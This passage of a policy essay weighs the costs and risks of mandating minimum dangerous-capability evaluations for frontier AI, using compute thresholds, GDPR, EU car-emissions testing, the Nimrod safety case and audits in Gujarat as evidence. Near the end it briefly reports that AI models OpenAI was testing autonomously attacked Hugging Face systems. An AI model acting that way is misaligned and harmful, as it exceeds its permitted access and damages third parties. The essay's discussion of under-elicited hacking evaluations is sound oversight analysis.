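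The computing figure is the least certain. PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 research papers, is one of the most expensive benchmarks in Hugging Face's list, at about $9,500 for a single run. If all nine benchmarks cost that much, the computing bill would be $6.8 million. Testers could avoid most of that cost by trying each set-up once and repeating only the best ones. Many of these prices also include an AI company's profit, which a developer doesn't pay when it runs its own model.

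Spending more doesn't reliably produce a higher score. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to run got 40% of the tasks right, while another got 42% for $171. But tests with tight limits on computing can still understate capability, as *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, confirms for agents. The computing bill for a serious evaluation will probably grow as agents become able to use longer runs.

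A company that has to invent its own tests would pay far more. IFP budgets $24.6 million a year for the government centre to develop evaluations and standards, compared with $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the field. IFP expects finished tests to last many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for a developer, because the Code requires developers to keep up with the state of the art.

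Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million and says evaluation still looks like "a rounding error" beside it. That is true if only the benchmark runs are counted. With staff and outsiders included, the $2.9 million estimate is 3% to 6% of the training cost, and the $5.3 million estimate is 5% to 11%. A model that needed a tenth as much computing might cost $5 million to $10 million to train, and the cheaper of the two evaluations would add 30% to 60% to that cost.

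### What the published estimates cover

Rinehart's article compares official estimates of compliance time for three rules with estimates from chatbots. Two are California privacy rules, one on assessing risks to personal data and one on letting consumers opt out of automated decisions. The third is a proposed federal rule that would require companies with very large models or computing clusters to report quarterly to the Bureau of Industry and Security. As he describes them, none of the rules requires a company to find out what dangerous things an AI model can do.

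| Hours in the first year, per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 | 400–580 |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Rinehart asked each chatbot to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate the hours compliance would take. He concluded that officials were probably underestimating the work, but the first-year results are more mixed. ChatGPT's estimate for federal reporting was below the official figure, and most of its range for automated decisions was lower too. Claude's estimate for federal reporting was four times ChatGPT's.

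Rinehart didn't check the chatbots' answers against the hours that companies worked. The answers may reflect what people say about red tape rather than how long the paperwork takes. He calls all of the estimates "heroic" and offers the chatbots' figures as a gut check. They aren't reliable enough for much more than that.

He has better evidence that official figures are unreliable. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal estimates of paperwork in 2018, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors went both ways, we can't infer from them whether the estimates for AI rules are too high or too low.

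The federal reporting rule is the closest of the three to the laws discussed here, because it was aimed at some of the same companies. Officials expected it to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 each. Industry groups said that estimate was far too low. Even Claude's figure of 1,140 hours, at $148 an hour, would cost only about $169,000, or 6% of the $2.9 million evaluation.

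Rinehart also cites an estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company from Peko Wan, who runs Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Even the lower figure equals about 3,850 hours of work at the consultant's rate. These numbers may give some idea of the cost of publishing a framework and filing reports, which is most of what the state laws require. They leave out elicitation, which would be the main expense under a mandated minimum.

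### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small company

Suppose a rule requires an evaluation that costs $5 million. That is 10% of a company's annual budget if the budget is $50 million, but only 0.1% if it is $5 billion. The smaller company can't save money by testing less thoroughly, because the criminals who might misuse its model are no less skilled than those who might misuse the larger company's.

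Large companies usually release more models, which narrows the gap. If the bigger company tested six models a year at $5 million each, it would spend $30 million, or 0.6% of its budget. It could reuse its tests and scaffolds, so later evaluations would probably be cheaper than the first.

The gap widens further because a rule adds only the cost of work that a company wouldn't have done anyway, and large developers already do much of what the rules require. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. If the bigger company would have spent $4 million per model anyway, the rule costs it an extra $1 million per model, while a newcomer with no testing team pays the full $5 million.

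A small company may avoid the evaluation by building products on another company's model, which leaves the market with one fewer independent developer. This is the most serious version of the competition objection, because a 0.1% price rise wouldn't bother customers much, but the market could lose a competitor that would have pushed prices down.

Governments could reduce the fixed cost by paying for tests that every developer can use. According to Hugging Face, laboratories, academics and auditors each pay to run the same benchmarks because few of them share detailed results. A newcomer would still have to elicit its own model's capabilities, but it could start from tests and tools that others had already debugged.

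### Who objects, and who would pay

PYMNTS's *As Congress Considers a Ban On State AI Regs* (2025) reports that IBM and Meta, both large companies, argued that New York's RAISE Act would place unworkable burdens on small developers. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that it would apply only to the largest companies, those spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. A $5 million evaluation would be at most 5% of such a company's training spending and a smaller share of its total budget.

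Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, made a fuller case in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). Perault and Ramaswamy write that large companies may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers, while a start-up often has no general counsel or head of policy. They argue that impact assessments take time away from work on the product, and that assessing catastrophic risks might distract a small team from routine safety problems that affect more people.

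They also argue that a small developer has few ways to avoid a state's law. A developer that publishes its weights can't stop someone else from offering the model in New York, even if its licence forbids this. But this matters for a start-up only if the law's size threshold is low enough to cover it. Of their three main examples, RAISE wouldn't cover a typical start-up, by Bores's account. The other two, a Californian bill and a Colorado law, concern discrimination by automated systems rather than dangerous capabilities.

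The laws and proposals draw the line in different places.

| Rule | Computing threshold (operations) | Company size | Expected reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | 10²⁵ | No minimum | 5 to 15 providers, as the Code's drafters assumed |
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500m for the main duties | About five to eight companies, according to Brookings |
| RAISE Act, as Bores described it in 2025 | – | At least $100m spent on training | The very largest companies |
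| Anthropic's proposal since June 2026 | 10²⁵ | Large developers | More of Anthropic's own models |

The revenue threshold in SB 53 rules out the 10% case. If California added a $5 million evaluation to the law's main duties, a company just over the threshold would pay 1% of its revenue. In the EU, a company with a $50 million budget could face the full cost if it trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. It could write simpler reports under the Code, but would still have to do the same elicitation. The fixed-cost objection is therefore stronger against the Code than against the American laws, provided that small companies train models of that size.

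Any threshold creates a sudden jump in cost. In the Californian example, a company would owe nothing on $499 million in revenue but $5 million on $501 million. Brookings reports a worry that companies will stay just under the computing limit or arrange their business to avoid the revenue limit. Giving up sales to save 1% of revenue makes little sense. Staying under the computing limit may be easier, because companies can do it by training more efficiently, which they already want to do.

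Exempt companies may still face some pressure to comply. Brookings expects the practices in SB 53 to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, and reports that some venture capital investors fear higher costs for the companies they fund. If a bank will only buy from AI suppliers that can show an independent evaluation, a start-up that wants to sell to it will have to pay for one whether or not the law requires it.

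### Does computing power still identify the frontier?

Anthropic has given lawmakers a reason to doubt the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published data on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less". The post adds that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so Anthropic didn't get below the threshold by leaving out that stage.

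Anthropic is probably still covered by SB 53. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, points out that it says only "most", so the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, which it defines by the 10²⁶ threshold. A company covered by the law could therefore release a very capable model below the threshold without having to publish a report on it.

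Brookings states that no current model reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training. This seems inconsistent with its own count of five to eight covered companies. It also looks wrong for 2026, since EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading frontier models at around 10²⁷.

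Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued on the same day as Kaplan that relying only on a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs would miss capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, he said this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

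David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In October he warned that a draft bill from Anthropic that used this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he said that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of what leading models use, and that smaller developers would struggle with costs that rich laboratories could absorb.

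Four days later, Anthropic's figures undercut part of that argument. If several frontier Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, they used less than ten times a threshold of 10²⁵. Sacks's other point is harder to dismiss. Computing gets cheaper, so more companies will be able to afford a fixed number of operations each year. Training methods also improve, so a dangerous model will need fewer operations. A fixed threshold can therefore end up covering companies with unremarkable models while missing a few dangerous models.

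Adding a revenue test protects small companies but does nothing about a dangerous model from one of them. It also weakens the charge that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups, since Anthropic's recommendation, as IT之家 reports it, concerns large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it can't see their data. However, a company that already has a testing team can evaluate a few more models for much less than it would cost to set up testing from scratch.

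Other measures of a model's training have similar weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories set shared limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan objects that this ignores what reinforcement learning adds. In an example Radar Digital gives from Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities.

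A law could use capability as its threshold, but someone would then have to test a model to learn whether the law required testing. A cheap first screen could keep that affordable. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut a 14,000-question benchmark to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. Savings that large apply to simple question-and-answer tests. The best methods for agent tests cut costs by a factor of only two to three and a half, and the most worrying skills tend to need agent tests.

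### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and put similar duties on companies of very different sizes. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study in which small companies' profits fell by 12% after the law, compared with less than 5% for large ones. This fits the fixed-cost argument, but it doesn't show that large companies took customers from small ones.

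Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg looked at market shares directly in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the law took effect. In the week after it took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms.

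The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, though they persisted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators watched most closely. The increase came from websites' choices about whom to work with, so it doesn't directly measure what compliance costs a small supplier. The nearest equivalent in AI would be customers avoiding small developers that lack an official evaluation, which could happen even if the law exempted those developers.

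*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, found a larger effect on small producers. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, the researchers estimated that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

Many apps earn little or nothing, so even a modest legal cost can make an app not worth keeping. The same cost is much less likely to make a company abandon a model it has spent $50 million training. The GDPR also has no general exemption for companies below a revenue threshold like SB 53's. The evidence is a good reason not to impose a large fixed cost on everyone, but it is much less relevant to a rule that covers only a handful of very large companies.

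### What large developers lobbied for

In the disputes over the Code and SB 53, the industry mostly pushed for looser testing rules. Large developers would have a reason to lobby for strict rules if those rules protected them from competition.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards mandatory checks. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits of the largest AI companies. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. Such audits would burden OpenAI but not start-ups, so they would be a poor way to keep start-ups out of the market. The bill would also override state laws, and a company might accept an audit in exchange for a single national rule. Because Lehane supported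 only parts of the bill, it is unclear how much testing OpenAI would accept.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, combined a low computing threshold with light duties. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), it would have required independent evaluators to check developers' models but let the evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for the evaluators. To block a dangerous model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have considered how blocking the model would harm the developer. The bill would also have overridden many state laws on frontier AI.

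Hashim thinks the draft shows Anthropic putting its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language at policymakers' request, and didn't include everything the company wanted in law. He also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and Anthropic promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

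The draft looks more like an attempt to limit what the government could do to Anthropic than a plan to raise rivals' costs. Its evaluator rules would probably have made compliance cheaper for everyone. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If he is right, the $580,000 estimated above for an external evaluator could fall substantially. Small developers would then have less reason to object, but officials would learn less from each evaluation.

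## Would a minimum turn evaluation into box-ticking?

A minimum is worth the delay and expense only if the extra testing reveals something about the model. Opponents fear that developers would do just enough to satisfy an inspector. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the general problem Goodhart's Law. Once a measure becomes a target for compliance, people work towards the measure and lose sight of the result it was meant to track.

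Testers could fill the required hours with useless work, and developers that would have tested longer could stop at the minimum. The required methods could go out of date. Reporting could also take up the best testers' time.

### Two teams, twenty days each

In this invented example, two teams test the same model on the 50 hacking challenges from the first section, where a score of 20 triggers extra safeguards. Each team has four people, the same computing budget and 20 business days. Both give the model a command line, and by day three the model has scored 14 in both teams' tests.

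Team A spends the next 12 days rewording the prompt and rerunning all 50 challenges with each new version. The scores stay between 12 and 15. The team spends the last five days writing a report, in which it concludes that the score has levelled off at about 14.

Team B spends days four to six reading the logs of the 36 failures. In 15 of them, the testing software stopped the model's programs after 30 seconds, although cracking a password or scanning a network can take several minutes. An engineer raises the limit, and the model solves nine of the 15, which brings the score to 23. The team uses the remaining days to check the result and write it up.

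The two timesheets look the same. Team A worked honestly, and its report even shows the plateau that normally makes a low score more convincing. An input rule based on days, staff or computing power would pass both teams. A list of required techniques would also pass both, because each team used tools and several prompts.

Team A's box-ticking would be visible in its logs as hundreds of runs with hardly any change to the set-up and the same fixable error again and again. Another sign would be an outsider with ordinary tools getting a much higher score soon after launch.

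The Code gives officials some chance of spotting this, because each Model Report must include at least five random samples from every relevant evaluation. If 15 of Team A's 50 logs contain the time-out, the chance that five samples include at least one of them is

1 − C(35,5) / C(50,5) ≈ 85%

where C(n,5) is the number of ways to choose five logs from n. If the fault affected only three challenges, the chance would fall to 28%. Someone at the AI Office would also have to read the samples and recognise the problem.

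The public has less information. DLA Piper (2025) doesn't list days worked, attempts allowed or sample logs among the contents of a transparency report under SB 53, so both teams' employers could publish equally compliant reports.

Some published evaluations go well beyond box-ticking. METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and vouched for none of them, whereas a tester who only wanted to tick a box would have picked one. Still, METR is an outside organisation with a reputation for careful testing, so its work is weak evidence of what happens inside companies.

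### When the minimum becomes the maximum

Suppose five developers would have tested their models for 5, 8, 10, 15 and 40 days. If a 20-day minimum moved them all to 20, the average would rise from 15.6 days to 20, but the most careful developer would halve its testing. Society could still be worse off if that developer had the most dangerous model.

If a minimum turned evaluation into box-ticking, test lengths would cluster at the Code's 20 days and the longest tests would get shorter. The recent testing windows listed earlier were all shorter than 20 days, so the figure has not yet worked as a minimum for outside testers, let alone a maximum. Developers may have tested for longer internally, but they rarely publish those figures.

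Developers might also cut back their promises, because California and Illinois hold them to whatever they publish. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) looked for such changes by collecting every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version, and Zhu tracked 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

Of the changes he traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, such as changelogs and blog posts, developers didn't clearly identify 64% of the material changes and didn't mention 30% even in general terms. Weakened commitments went unannounced more often than strengthened ones (70% versus 52%).

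These figures are consistent with companies retreating to a legal minimum, but there are other explanations. Competition could have led companies to promise less without any law, and a company may drop a promise because it has found a better test. The commitments cover security and governance as well as evaluation. Zhu left out the reports on individual models, so a developer that promised less may have kept testing just as much.

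The method also has a weakness. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of the rows individually. Three further runs of the model produced mostly consistent codes, but no other person coded the changes independently.

One document in the collection, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, does look like a product of the law. Anthropic publishes it alongside its older safety policy, and the framework's promise to explain material updates within 30 days follows California's wording almost exactly. Copying a statute's wording is normal legal caution and doesn't show that the testing is poor. The framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them and will find it harder to tell whether the company is promising less.

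The Code, as Future of Life Institute reproduces it, requires a changelog that describes how and why a framework has changed, and California requires companies to justify each material modification. Zhu argues that companies should have to list every changed commitment, because a general explanation can leave out the important ones.

### When the test goes out of date

If required methods were falling behind, developers would keep reporting the same techniques and benchmarks after the newest models had mastered them. Official test scores would also diverge from what people could get from the same models after launch. European car regulators have seen a similar gap between test results and real-world use grow for two decades.

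The EU set binding limits in 2009 on the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. Manufacturers showed compliance in a laboratory, where a car on rollers followed a fixed driving pattern last amended in the 1990s. A car that emitted less in the laboratory than on the road is much like an under-elicited model, because in both cases the official result makes the product look less harmful than it is.

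*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a study from the International Council on Clean Transportation, compared official fuel consumption figures for cars with their fuel use on the road. It combined data from 15 sources, including drivers' fuel logs, company fuel cards and magazine road tests, covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The cars emitted about 8% more CO₂ on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39% more by 2017.

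Official emissions fell by 30% over the same period, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, while estimated emissions on the road fell by only 10%. The researchers attribute most of the growing gap to manufacturers optimising their cars for the test and exploiting loopholes in it. For example, manufacturers supplied the air and rolling resistance figures that the laboratory used to set the rollers, and independent testers measured higher resistance. The gap tended to jump when a company redesigned a model, which fits that explanation.

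Drivers who log their own fuel may not be typical, but that bias would have to grow every year to explain the trend, and all 15 sources showed the gap widening. Tietge and colleagues also point out that the system penalised honest manufacturers, since those reporting less realistic figures could meet their targets more cheaply. A developer that elicits thoroughly could be penalised in the same way if its higher score triggers safeguards that a less careful rival avoids.

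From 2017 the EU phased in a more realistic test. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, found that it narrowed the gap a lot. In one set of German drivers' logs, the gap for cars with combustion engines peaked at about 37% under the old test and was 11% to 12% for cars registered between 2021 and 2023. But the gap was rising again. Fuel meters inside the cars, which give a better sample, showed a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for cars registered in 2023.

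The new test failed for plug-in hybrids, which run on either a battery or an engine. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times as much CO₂ on the road as their official figures, mainly because those figures were based on far more battery driving than people actually did. An AI evaluation can go wrong in the same way if testers misjudge which tools people will connect to the model.

The fuel meters give officials a check that manufacturers can't easily prepare for. New cars have had to carry them since 2021, and according to the European Environment Agency, the European Commission must use the readings to make sure the laboratory figures stay representative. Under the same law, the Commission must also consider adjusting each manufacturer's official performance from 2030 to reflect the gap between the laboratory figures and the meter readings.

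For AI, officials could compare a developer's score with the best result that independent evaluators get after launch. This comparison would be less complete than the one for cars, because a car's meter records every journey, while criminals don't report what they have managed to do with a model.

The old car test specified the procedure in detail and stayed in use for decades. The Code is more flexible because it names elicitation techniques only as examples. The car evidence is therefore strongest against a rule that names particular benchmarks or tools. The 20-day example could also become outdated if measuring newer models' capabilities requires much longer runs.

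### When paperwork takes over

If reporting were crowding out testing, evaluators would spend a growing share of their time on documents, and each model would get fewer or shallower tests. Published frameworks and reports don't show how their authors spent their time. Companies complained about this shift from testing to paperwork while the EU was drafting the Code, but didn't say how many hours it took. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which proposes more reporting on the models that companies use internally, leaves the time and staff required out of its analysis. It suggests that companies could limit the work by reusing the confidential quarterly reports they must already submit under SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

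The highest estimate Rinehart collected for the proposed federal reporting rule was 1,140 hours in the first year. The 20-person evaluation team priced in the previous section would work about 9,600 hours in three months, so the reporting would equal roughly 12% of its time over those months. The 1,140-hour estimate came from a chatbot, and lawyers could do much of the writing. Still, the loss of evaluation time could be serious if most of those hours fell on the two or three people who knew how to build the scaffolds.

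The best-known case of safety paperwork displacing safety comes from the Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Regulations introduced in 2002 required a "safety case" for military aircraft, a document that identifies the ways an aircraft could fail catastrophically and shows how its operators will prevent those failures. BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the Nimrod, did most of the work on that aircraft's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team finished it. The process took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

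*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, describes how little that effort achieved. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was among these hazards, and the ministry's team later classed it as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

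The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. AI testers could easily make the same mistake if a developer's earlier models had caused no disaster. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that military safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety". They were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and argued that equipment was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. He noted that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints, including one about auditors who chased "paper trails"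 without checking what was happening on the ground. Illinois's compliance audit would be vulnerable to that criticism.

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the Nimrod safety case diverted resources from managing safety, and that consultancy fees for a second safety case exceeded £3 million. Neither claim shows how much useful engineering the paperwork displaced. People study the Nimrod because it went wrong, so it shows that an expensive mandatory assessment can miss an obvious danger, but not how often that happens.

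Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable". He recommended that they be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. His complaint was about consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, so his advice conflicts less than it seems to with proposals to bring in outside AI evaluators. An evaluator with deep access to a model spends weeks working on it. His recommendations are a better argument for letting hands-on testers write the reports than for leaving all testing to the developer.

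### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside checks can become a formality when the checker depends on the company for its next job. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, that tested whether different incentives would make the auditors more honest.

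The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of similar size. Factories in one group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of those auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

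Under the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported emissions below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, presumably because a factory that claimed to be very clean would attract more attention. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

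The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure how much of the effect came from random assignment, higher fees or repeat visits. They think the parts reinforce one another. For example, an auditor who might be caught filing a lenient report still has a reason to file one if the factory decides whether to rehire it. The regulator's power to close a factory or cut off its electricity also mattered.

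Illinois has adopted only part of this arrangement. The auditor's fee can't depend on the findings, but the developer still hires the auditor, as it would under the federal FRONTIER Act, and the auditor may want to be rehired. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) comes closer to the Gujarat experiment. It proposes that the government accredit private verifiers and eventually assign one for each type of risk.

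With repeat visits, a second team would have rerun a sample of Team A's work and might well have found the time-out. But pollution is easier to check than elicitation. Two competent engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two competent AI teams can get different scores from the same model. If officials punished every tester whose score was too low, they would sometimes punish testers who were only unlucky or uninspired. Repeated scores just below a danger threshold would be more suspicious, like the readings just under the limit in Gujarat.

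### Is voluntary testing any better?

Supporters of a minimum reply that developers can tick boxes even without a law. Team A could also work for a company that tests voluntarily, and commercial pressure would give its managers little reason to ask for more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports gaps in every developer's framework reviewed. Zhu's comparison includes revisions to frameworks that began as voluntary commitments, so promises can weaken with little involvement from regulators.

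The emissions data also support a binding rule, despite the manipulation. European carmakers regulated themselves voluntarily for about ten years before 2009. According to the on-road estimates of Tietge and colleagues, average emissions fell by only 2% between 2001 and 2008, or about 0.3% a year. Between 2008 and 2017, with binding limits in force for most of the period, they fell by 8%, or about 1% a year. The official figures greatly exaggerated the improvement, but emissions still fell about three times as fast as before. Better technology or changes in what people bought may explain some of the faster decline.

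A formal requirement can still do harm if it makes people overconfident. A cautious customer who might distrust a score of 14 if there were no minimum may take Team A's report as proof of safety after an official process. Haddon-Cave saw this in the military, where safety cases had "lulled people into a sense of false security". A minimum is more likely to help if officials describe a pass as evidence that a company did a certain amount of testing, not as a certificate that the model is safe.

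### Who decides what "state of the art" means?

Another reply is that outcome rules avoid the problem because they don't reward hours or paperwork. Under the Code, Team A's employer could be in breach even after 20 days of work, since a capable attacker would have noticed that the model's programs kept stopping.

Officials enforcing an outcome rule still need a way to measure the outcome. The EU's car limits let manufacturers cut emissions however they liked, but the fixed test gave them a cheaper way to comply than cutting emissions on the road. The Code avoids a fixed test by requiring "state-of-the-art" elicitation, so someone has to judge whether a company's work meets that standard.

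The developer makes the first judgement when it writes its risk scenarios and plans its tests. One recital in the Code allows developers to use less advanced methods if these can conclusively rule out a risk, and another encourages recognition for developers that achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means. Both provisions protect useful innovation, but a developer could cite either to defend a low-effort test.

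The AI Office can then disagree, and its best evidence would be a higher score from its own evaluation. Suppose a developer reports a score of 14 in March, and the office gets 26 from the same model in September. The office would have a strong case if it used a scaffold published in January. If the scaffold came out in June, the developer could fairly say that it didn't exist at the time of its tests. The dispute would be hardest to settle if a rival had been using the scaffold privately since January, because the developer couldn't have copied it, but a well-resourced attacker might have invented something similar.

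To settle such disputes, officials would need a dated record of which techniques were available and how well they worked. The Code's drafters recommended that the AI Office issue continuing guidance on compliance as technology develops. They also warned that it was "nobody's job" at the office to follow the frontier of AI development, and proposed a dedicated foresight unit. Without its own knowledge of the frontier, the office would have to rely on the companies it regulates to explain what good elicitation is.

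A vague standard also gives officials room to treat companies differently. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* makes this complaint about the export controls that the US government placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. It argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but received a vastly different response, and that the administration never explained why it lifted the controls. Those controls weren't an elicitation standard, but officials who could declare a company's testing inadequate could use that power just as unevenly. A rule that required 20 days would leave less room for favouritism.

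Clear violations, such as testing a coding agent without tools, should be easier to prove, so the standard can probably be enforced against very weak testing. It would probably be much harder to enforce against a team like Team A, which used accepted techniques but overlooked a fault.

The American state laws contain no elicitation standard for regulators to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that California's law may be enforceable only in fairly egregious cases, because it has no strong requirement for third-party verification. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. If California added an elicitation standard and kept that limit, a developer could save money by skipping a $2.9 million evaluation and paying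 the fine for one violation. The EU's maximum of 3% of global turnover would deter a large company much more.

A federal standard would face the same problem of definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal for national rules describes the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessor institutions those rules would depend on. Most of these don't exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of what is missing.

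## What does under-testing cost, and who pays for it?

Supporters of a mandated minimum want to correct an externality in which a developer that cuts elicitation short can launch sooner but bears little of the harm from a danger it misses. The problem is worse when the harm is larger and when the developer bears less of it.

The problem is much smaller for minor harms. If a model helps a fraudster steal $50,000, the developer can afford to compensate the victim, and after enough similar complaints it has a reason to fix the model. The incentive is weakest for rare and very large harms, which dangerous capability evaluations test for.

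### How much does the developer already pay?

Courts, customers and insurers can all make a developer bear some of the harm. Take an attack that does $10 billion of damage. Its victims can recover money from the developer only if someone traces the attack to the developer's model, a court holds the developer responsible, and the company can pay. If there is a 50% chance of tracing the attack and then a 40% chance of winning in court, and the company can pay a quarter of the damages, it should expect to pay

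50% × 40% × 25% = 5% of the harm, or $500 million

These numbers are invented, but each step is a real obstacle. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* shows how hard tracing can be. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to the police, but it didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that models it was testing had carried out the attack. A developer that publishes its weights usually has no record of what other people do with them.

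Proving fault may be harder still when a criminal has misused the model. The developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm, or that a rival's model would have worked just as well. If a minimum were mandated, victims could point to a developer's failure to meet it, but a developer that had met it could cite this in its defence.

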